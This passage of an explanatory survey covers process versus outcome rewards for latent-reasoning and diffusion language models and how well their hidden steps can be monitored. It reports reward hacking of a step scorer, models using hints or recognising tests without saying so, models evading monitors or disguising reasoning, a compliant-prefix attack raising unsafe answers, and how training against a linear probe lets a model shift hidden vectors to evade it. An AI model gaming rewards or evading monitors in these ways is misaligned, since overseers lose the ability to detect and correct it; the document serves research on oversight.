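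Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions from the same generator. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of MATH-500 problems. It beat the outcome model, which did only slightly better than majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published after the base model's training data was collected, the process model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome model 63.8 percent and majority voting 61.3 percent.

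The two large models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for all methods. The large process model, instead of people, labelled the training data for smaller reward models. Labels for each step worked best, followed by labels for whole solutions and then checks of the final answer.

This comparison separates two benefits of process judgments. Replacing answer checks with labels for whole solutions extends the judgment to the reasoning, because the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Moving to step labels adds the location of the first mistake. Only the first change adds information that better credit assignment could never recover from answer checks.

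Lightman and colleagues tested reward models for selecting solutions and deliberately did not use them to train the generator. Training can push a generator toward solutions that fool the reward model, so a reward model that selects solutions well will not necessarily train a generator well. Annotators marked a step positive if they found it both correct and reasonable, so the labels also mix two senses of a good step.

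### Step scores that come from outcomes

Human labels are expensive, and many later projects replaced them with automatic ones. Xie and colleagues describe the standard approach, which again relies on completing the output repeatedly from each step. Researchers call the resulting scorers process reward models, the same name they use for the model trained on human labels, but these scores only predict final results, like those of the value networks for image generators. Some projects also use a language model as a judge to filter the labels, which restores some information about the steps themselves.

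Using any step score in reinforcement learning also requires a rule for combining the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, standardises all the step scores in a group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{\text{steps } j \text{ ending at or after } t} \tilde r_{i,j}.$$

Adding the step scores makes sense if each score measures how much its own step contributed. If the scores instead estimate the chance of success, adding them has the same problem as with Q-functions: the longer a solution looks promising, the higher its total. Standardising the scores doesn't solve this, because it subtracts one average for the whole group, whereas an advantage subtracts the value of the particular state before each step.

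### The case for supervising process

Much of the interest in judging a system's process comes from concerns about safety as well as accuracy. In a 2022 essay, Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI assistant for scientific literature, argued that developers should, wherever possible, judge systems by how they work. The essay describes a spectrum from dividing a task into parts that people understand and supervise directly to optimising a whole system for its results.

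Ought gives two main reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, don't produce results in time to train on them. Capable systems may also learn to game whatever measure of success people use. The essay compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no long record of similar telescopes to rely on, so their confidence came from understanding its parts and its deployment plan.

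The essay's example of the opposite case is MuZero, whose networks have to work well together but need not make sense to people. Ought therefore recommends limiting the use of intermediate states that people cannot interpret. Diffusion models and looped models do most of their computation in such states, so their design conflicts with that advice.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training can nearly always improve a system on any single measure, and that it may cause the system's parts to lose their separate meanings. One reader of Ought's essay doubted that developers would resist training this way once a product depended on results. Another replied that they might, because a system selected only for its results may fail in unfamiliar situations. The growing use of reinforcement learning on image and text generators suggests that developers are strongly tempted to train for results, at least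 where results are easy to check.

### Approval without credit for later results

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from 2025, trains each step on an overseer's approval and any immediate reward, without passing back credit from what actually happens later. The overseer judges each proposed step in advance and may consider its likely long-term effects.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the final judgment is whether the program passes. Easy tests lead to success 95 percent of the time and thorough ones 60 percent of the time, so the step gain is higher for easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer might score the thorough tests 0.9 and the easy ones 0.3. Later success does not affect the credit for writing the tests, so the model has no incentive to write easy tests to simplify its later task.

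The drawback is that the model cannot learn from results that the overseer failed to foresee. If an unusual type of test turns out to work very well, its success doesn't make the model more likely to write such tests until the overseer's opinion changes. Judging a step well may also require knowing nearly everything that led up to it, which takes a lot of work in long projects. And the model can still learn to make a step look better than it is, because its credit comes from the overseer's approval.

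How MONA applies to an iterative generator depends on what counts as a step. If the step is a finished plan that an overseer approves or rejects, MONA blocks credit from the later consequences of carrying it out. But the denoising steps or loops that produced the plan still receive credit from its approval, so the problem of judging intermediate behaviour by a final result remains within the plan. Applying MONA there would require someone to judge the intermediate states themselves.

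### Grading text decoded from hidden states

One way to judge a hidden state is to turn it into text. Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, tried this with Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. After each of eight loops, the method decodes the current state into a passage of text. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, gives every passage one score for quality and one for progress. The method rescales both to lie between 0 and 1 and averages them into $R_k$. The total reward for a trajectory is

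$$R = 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{final answer correct}] + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1} R_k.$$

Ren trained the model on 500 grade-school problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, including the original model with 32 loops for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 loops | 13.49 | 5.61 | 24.07 |
| Trained on final answers only | 14.54 | 6.32 | 24.62 |
| Trained with graded states as well | 17.76 | 6.94 | 26.13 |
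| Original, 32 loops | 24.87 | 11.24 | 27.97 |

The grades accounted for about three quarters of the improvement on GSM8K. With only four loops, they made almost no difference. The score was 8.59 percent, compared with 8.36 percent for the original model. Ren suggests the early states do not contain enough reasoning to grade.

The details of the grading make this weaker evidence for process judgments than it seems. The grader sees the correct answer, and its instructions tie the progress score mainly to whether each passage's answer is right:

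| Previous passage | Current passage | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Right | Right | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 to 0.3 |

This score mostly measures when the model first reaches the right answer. It avoids the cyclist's mistake, at least when values are taken from the middle of each range, because moving from right to wrong and back earns about 2.0, while staying right for two passages earns 2.4. The quality score assesses the writing itself, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the progress score.

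The formula adds up eight grades instead of averaging them, so the graded passages can contribute up to 2.3 points and a correct answer only 0.7, although Ren describes the weights as putting the final answer first. The method also combines everything into one advantage for the whole trajectory, so a good third passage raises the credit for the complete response without singling out the third loop.

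A more basic difficulty is that the grader judges text decoded from the state, not the state itself. One hidden vector gives the probabilities of only one next token, so producing a whole passage takes further computation, which may supply some of the passage's reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which studies the same model, describes decoding its states either by applying the output layer directly or by first passing them through Huginn's final blocks. A grader could read different text from the same state, depending on which method the developer chose.

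The text decoded from an intermediate loop can be wrong even when the final answer is right. In one published example, a man turns 30 trees into 750 planks, makes tables from 15 planks each and sells them for 300 dollars apiece. In the passage decoded after the third loop, every plank sells for 300 dollars and the profit is 222,000 dollars. The final answer is 12,000 dollars, which is correct. Ren says that the grader sometimes gives such errors too much credit, and that the model might learn phrases that the grader scores highly without reasoning any better. Williams and Tureci also object to the cost of decoding every state and having an outside model grade it.

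### A score that rose while accuracy fell

Xie and colleagues tried a ready-made process reward model on the masked diffusion language model LLaDA. The reward model had been trained to score complete reasoning written in order. Every 16 denoising steps, they inserted a marker for the end of a reasoning step and passed the partly filled text to the reward model. They used the average score as a training reward alongside the usual one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

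| Training method | GSM8K, 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | MATH-500, 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO | 72.6 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| diffu-GRPO with the step scorer | 71.7 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

On MATH, the average step score rose steadily during training while accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit weaknesses in the scorer. Each training round also took more than twice as long, and the scorer often returned invalid values, which the researchers replaced with zeros.

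Gaming is a plausible explanation for the falling accuracy, but it is hard to separate from the scorer's other problems. A text with blanks and later sentences already in place is unlike the solutions the scorer was trained on. Replacing invalid scores with zeros penalised some texts for their format, regardless of their reasoning. The final drop in accuracy was also modest, at 6 to 16 of the 500 MATH problems, and accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly at one length. The experiment shows that this scorer was unreliable on unfinished text, but one trained on partly filled solutions might do better.

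LSRL's grader may have been harder to exploit because it had the right answer and its instructions tied much of the score to that answer. This also made it a less independent judge of the steps. A grader without the answer would have to recognise good reasoning from the steps alone. If the steps were hidden vectors, it would have to rely on decoded text, which may leave out part of what the vectors contribute.

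## What hidden steps contribute to the answer, and how well they can be monitored

Text decoded from a hidden vector can show information that does not affect the answer. Overseers therefore need to check separately whether a hidden step affects the answer, whether people can read its content, and whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from it.

Suppose a model solves the pens problem with one continuous thought. The thought might decode to "84" even though the model would still answer 79 without it, or to nonsense even though removing it makes the answer wrong. Whatever the thought contains, a probe on the vector that produces the answer might detect that the model copied 79 from an answer key.

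Most of the evidence comes from models trained with COCONUT and CODI. COCONUT starts from written reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with a continuous thought. CODI uses a fixed number of thoughts from the start, and trains the hidden state just before the answer to match the state the same model reaches when it reasons in words. Both methods train models on supervised targets, such as written steps and correct answers, without reinforcement learning, so results from these models are only indirect evidence about models trained with RLTT or Latent Thought Credit.

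### Editing the facts behind an answer

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models still follow the required reasoning once it is hidden. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a Llama model (about one billion) on the logic puzzles in ProsQA. A simplified puzzle might state that Tom is a lorpus, every lorpus is a gimpus and every gimpus is a wumpus, then ask whether Tom is a wumpus or a yumpus. Changing the last statement to "every gimpus is a yumpus" changes the answer from wumpus to yumpus.

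A search program checked that each edit cut off the old answer and made the other one reachable. This worked for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. The rest had alternative routes, so no single edit could change the answer. If $A$ is the right answer before the edit and $B$ the right answer after it, counterfactual responsiveness is

$$\mathrm{CFR} = P(\text{model answers } B \text{ after the edit} \mid \text{model answers } A \text{ before it}).$$

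As GPT-2 trained with two and then three COCONUT thoughts, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, but its responsiveness fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. Two further training runs showed the same fall, and the Llama model's responsiveness dropped by 42 points at the same stages.

At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, responsiveness was 72.5 percent for GPT-2 with written reasoning, 16.6 percent with COCONUT and 3.8 percent with CODI. CODI hardly responded to edits at any point in training, whereas COCONUT learned to respond and then lost the ability.

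The selected COCONUT model answered only 18 percent of the edited puzzles correctly, whereas guessing between the two candidates would get about half right. Something that the edit left unchanged must have led the model to the original answer, which suggests a shortcut. The procedure that generated the original puzzles could have produced every edited one, though the edited puzzles might still be unfamiliar to the model in some way.

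The timing suggests that responsiveness falls because, once every step is hidden, the answer is the only training target left. Each time COCONUT replaces a written step with a hidden thought, it removes the text that the model had to predict there, so the thought is trained only through the prediction of later tokens. Responsiveness with three thoughts fell most on three-step puzzles, whose reasoning had just become fully hidden. When Jin and colleagues postponed the third thought by six passes through the training data, the fall came six passes later.

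A training target that covers only the answer cannot favour the full reasoning over a shortcut that works equally well in training. The same is true when steps are given credit based on a judgment of the final output.

Jin and colleagues then trained each hidden thought to predict the first token of the category reached in the written step it replaced. Like a process judgment, this target concerns the step itself. At the end of training, responsiveness was 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for ordinary COCONUT on the same schedule, and accuracy was also higher. However, about 70 percent of the originally correct answers still did not follow the edit, and the experiment covers only one task and one small model.

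### Removing or replacing thoughts

Jin and colleagues measured how much the thoughts themselves contributed by replacing all of them with random vectors of the same length. They also trained COCONUT on two versions of the GSM8K problems, one with two answer choices and one that asked for a number. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Task | First checkpoint tested | Last checkpoint tested |
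|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, two choices | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| GSM8K, open answer | 64.1 | 87.4 |

COCONUT's hidden steps became irrelevant on ProsQA and more important on open arithmetic. COCONUT beat written reasoning on the two-choice problems (86.8 against 82.8 percent) but did worse on the open ones (35.6 against 44.6 percent). A model can therefore outperform written reasoning even as it comes to rely less on its hidden steps. Answer format may not fully explain the difference, because the two GSM8K models were trained separately and the wrong options may have offered clues.

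The result depends on what replaces the thoughts. For the Llama model with CODI, replacing them with zeros changed 36.9 percent of ProsQA answers, while random vectors changed 1.4 percent and average thoughts 0.4 percent. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model encounters in normal use, so it can disrupt the calculation even when the content of the thought matters little.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set one latent thought at a time to zero. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20 percent of answers or more in several COCONUT and CODI models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed less than 10 percent. Some thoughts mattered much more than others, and in several models the most important ones came in the middle. Larger base models were less sensitive.

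They also traced how changing one step affected later steps. Written steps mainly influenced the next step, but thoughts often directly influenced much later thoughts. In COCONUT, the strongest links often ran from early thoughts to the last. A rule that credited a thought only for its effect on the next one would miss this influence.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues removed all the thoughts from trained GPT-2 models. They compared COCONUT and CODI with two controls. One follows COCONUT's training schedule but replaces the thoughts with learned pause tokens, so it feeds no hidden state back into the model. The other is a version of COCONUT that sometimes trains on examples from other stages of the schedule. The table gives accuracy in percent.

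| Model | ProsQA | Without thoughts | GSM8K | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| COCONUT, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

COCONUT needs its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph puzzles, which is consistent with the replacement tests. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without thoughts, probably because its training had continued to include written reasoning, which it could still use.

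A thought that a model doesn't need may still be able to change its answer. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought to which the model's training loss was most sensitive. On ProsQA, removing those directions from COCONUT's thoughts did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. They therefore treat influence as a matter of degree. Some amplifications were as large as a hundredfold, so this test is better evidence that a thought can affect the answer than that it normally does.

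### Readable patterns without hidden reasoning

Earlier researchers had found patterns in continuous thoughts that seemed meaningful. COCONUT's thoughts seemed to explore several routes through a graph at once, and CODI's seemed to store intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues reproduced both patterns and then checked whether they also appeared in the controls.

When COCONUT was stopped after each thought in the graph test, the probability it gave to next categories that lead to the right answer rose with each thought, as it would if the model were narrowing down a search. The pause-token model showed the same pattern, although it passes no thought from one step to the next. In arithmetic, vectors from the pause-token model decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. So finding "84" in a thought does not show that 84 was calculated in that thought or that the answer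 depends on it.

Different ways of reading the same thoughts can also give different results. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. When they scored the two answers directly after each thought, the model seemed to have settled on one early. When they placed the thought in a separate prompt and read off the next word, both answers kept substantial support until the last step.

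In a newer approach from Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write a whole description of a hidden vector and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

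The training reward measures how accurate the reconstruction is, so it scores the final output, and the description is an intermediate step. Descriptions are not directly rewarded for being true or easy to understand. The team found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked the audit findings with independent methods. Claude models write out their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a model that reasons mainly in continuous thoughts.

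### Detecting reliance on a hint

A monitor may not need to read a thought at all if it can recognise the behaviour that matters. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this with hints. They asked a model the same question twice, once with an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The model relied on the hint if

$$\hat y_{\text{hint}} \neq \hat y_{\text{no hint}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y_{\text{hint}} = \text{the suggested answer},$$

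where $\hat y$ is the model's answer. The monitor saw only the output or hidden states from the run with the hint. The suggested answers were all correct. A model would seldom reach a particular wrong answer by itself, so with wrong hints a monitor could do well just by checking whether the answers matched.

The models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Some answered without reasoning, some reasoned in words, and others used continuous thoughts through either CODI or SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to reconstruct one written step from each thought. Several of the original models made little use of hints, and a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5 to 30.7 percent. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to use hints, after which CODI answered 94.5 percent correctly with a hint and 54.4 percent without one.

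The monitors compared included a language model that read the output and a probe trained on the hidden states at the answer tokens. For CODI and SIM-CoT, a text monitor could also read words decoded from the thoughts through the output layer. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of hint use than to a random case without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The first number in each cell is for the type of data used in training, and the second is for a new dataset of the same kind.

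| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Commonsense, text | Commonsense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

On familiar data, the task and the monitor's access to hidden states mattered more for monitoring than whether the reasoning was latent. In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed that the model had used a hint, because the last calculation did not match the answer. This mismatch occurred in 79 percent of cases with hint use and 4 percent of cases without. On commonsense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the suggested answer, so the mismatch occurred in only 26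 percent of cases with hint use, compared with 7 percent of cases without.

SIM-CoT's extra supervision did not make the model easier to monitor. On commonsense questions, its decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "people" for every thought. Both latent models became much harder to monitor on new commonsense questions, where the probe for SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. Access to a model's internals is therefore a weaker substitute for readable reasoning on unfamiliar questions.

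The scores may also overstate how well the monitors detect hint use. After training, the model without reasoning answered about 25 percent of GSM8K problems correctly without a hint and nearly all with one. Almost every problem that was too hard for it therefore counted as a case of hint use. A monitor could score well by estimating how hard a problem is, which might explain how the text monitor reached 0.87 when the model output only an answer.

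Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one small base model and one kind of hint, and that they induced the behaviour through training. A larger model that started to exploit hints during reinforcement learning could leave different traces.

### Watching a text as it forms

Masked diffusion language models give a monitor more hidden states to use, because the network processes the whole text again at every denoising step. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to detect harmful requests from these hidden states. On three of four models, a linear probe that used the average over all steps did better than one that used only the last step, but usually by only one to three points.

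The probe's uncertainty along the way was more useful. If $d_s$ is the probe's score at step $s$, with positive scores meaning harmful and negative ones safe, the number of "hesitation" steps is

$$n_\tau = \sum_s \mathbf{1}\big[\,|d_s| < \tau\,\big].$$

If four steps score 2.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −1.5 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, the steps scoring 0.2 and −0.1 count as hesitation. The simple probe was wrong more often when there were more hesitation steps. D²-Monitor therefore sends cases with many of them to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch of generation that contains them. This saves computation and was more accurate than applying a larger probe to every case.

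These probes were trained on labels for the users' requests, not the models' answers. They show that hidden states contain information about a harmful request, which the prompt also contains, but not that the states reveal what the model will do. The probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. For two LLaDA models, they scored about 88 to 90 out of 100 on a set of real user conversations when trained on similar conversations, and 72 to 75 when trained on another dataset. A language model trained on that other dataset to classify requests scored 80.

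In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked the words that LLaDA and Dream predicted for positions that were still blank as the models responded to harmful requests. The words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the leading prediction in the first 8 percent of denoising steps. Those steps strongly affected the result. Placing a compliant phrase near the start of LLaDA's blank response raised the share of unsafe answers from 1 to 94 percent, and placing it three quarters of the way through still raised the share to 30 percent.

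Words associated with refusal were also the leading prediction at some point in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model committed them in only 4 percent. They remained active for an average of 7 steps in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. The 98 percent figure may overstate how often a refusal was under way, because a single brief prediction counted, and Dream's list of such words included "information" and "important". Still, someone who judges only the finished text cannot tell whether an unsafe answer was nearly a refusal.

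Wang and colleagues used this signal to change the output. If a refusal word stays likely enough for three steps early in generation, their method fixes it in the text before its probability can drop. The share of unsafe answers fell on most benchmarks, for example from 29 to 23 percent for LLaDA on HarmBench, with almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics.

### Readable reasoning or internal access

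Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a language model can do only so much computation before it emits a token, so it has to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem. Overseers can read these notes to follow part of its reasoning. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this was a unique but fragile opportunity for safety, and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Looped layers and continuous thoughts weaken the limit by letting a model do more computation before it has to write anything.

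Readable reasoning also lets people notice problems nobody had thought to look for. A probe needs examples of the behaviour it should detect and access to the model's hidden states, which outside researchers often don't have. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its answer. In the hint experiments on commonsense questions, a probe did better than a monitor that read the reasoning. Methods that describe hidden vectors in words may eventually reduce the need for labelled examples, though their descriptions also need checking.

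The choice became practical in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. According to Hashim, Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is the number of layers a calculation passes through in sequence, so 30 layers run four times are as deep as 120 layers run once. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

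GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI adds in a safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to do so in tests, and that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of its research. Fortune (2026) reported Pachocki's view that monitoring could become more difficult for reasons unrelated to the architecture. So it is unclear how much of the decline, if any, comes from looping.

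Microsoft's stated position is stricter. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a December 2026 report in which Microsoft argues that developers should give advanced AI agents more autonomy in research only if people can monitor them. The company also states in a draft code of conduct that humans cannot oversee what they cannot understand. Applied literally, this would count against heavy use of continuous thoughts unless tools for reading them become much more reliable.

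### Observing with a probe or training on it

An overseer with a working probe can use it only to observe, or can add its score to the training reward. Adding the score would give hidden steps their own training signal instead of a share of the final judgment, but a low score might then mean that the model has learned to evade the probe, rather than that the problem is absent.

Suppose a linear probe estimates from a hidden vector $h$ how likely it is that a model copied its answer, and training subtracts this estimate from the final judgment $r$:

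$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad r' = r - \lambda\, s(h).$$

The model can increase $r'$ by copying less. It can also shift its hidden vector by $-\alpha w$, which lowers the probe's score by $\alpha\|w\|^2$ whether or not the model still copies. If the answer does not depend on that direction, the shift leaves $r$ unchanged. This may be especially easy when thoughts hardly affect the answer, as in COCONUT's graph puzzles. Information about copying could remain in the vector's many other directions, which the probe does not measure.

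For example, a probe might flag 90 of 100 copied answers before training and only 10 answers afterwards. The model may have mostly stopped copying, or it may copy as often as before while the probe misses 90 of the 100 copied answers. The probe's scores alone can't distinguish these outcomes. The masked diffusion experiment in which a step scorer's ratings rose while accuracy fell was similarly ambiguous.

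Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor led models to disguise their written reasoning. They also cite attacks that hid behaviour from probes on hidden states. They leave open whether continuous thoughts would still reveal hint use under reinforcement learning, and which probes would remain most reliable.

A check that does not rely on the probe can help show whether the behaviour has really changed. In the hint experiments, researchers can compare the model's answers with and without the hint, which works however the model represents the hint internally. This requires an extra run for each question and a cause that researchers can remove, which would be difficult with something like a long-term plan. Developers could also keep a second probe out of training, but if it relies on the same features as the first, training may weaken both.

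Even when a probe is used only for observation, developers who discard every version of a model that sets it off may select a version that the probe fails to read. Choosing among ten versions gives far less opportunity for this than thousands of training updates that each follow the probe's gradient. Wang and colleagues' method for committing refusals acts on a signal without changing the model's weights, so it creates no pressure to hide the signal unless later training rewards the outputs the method produces.
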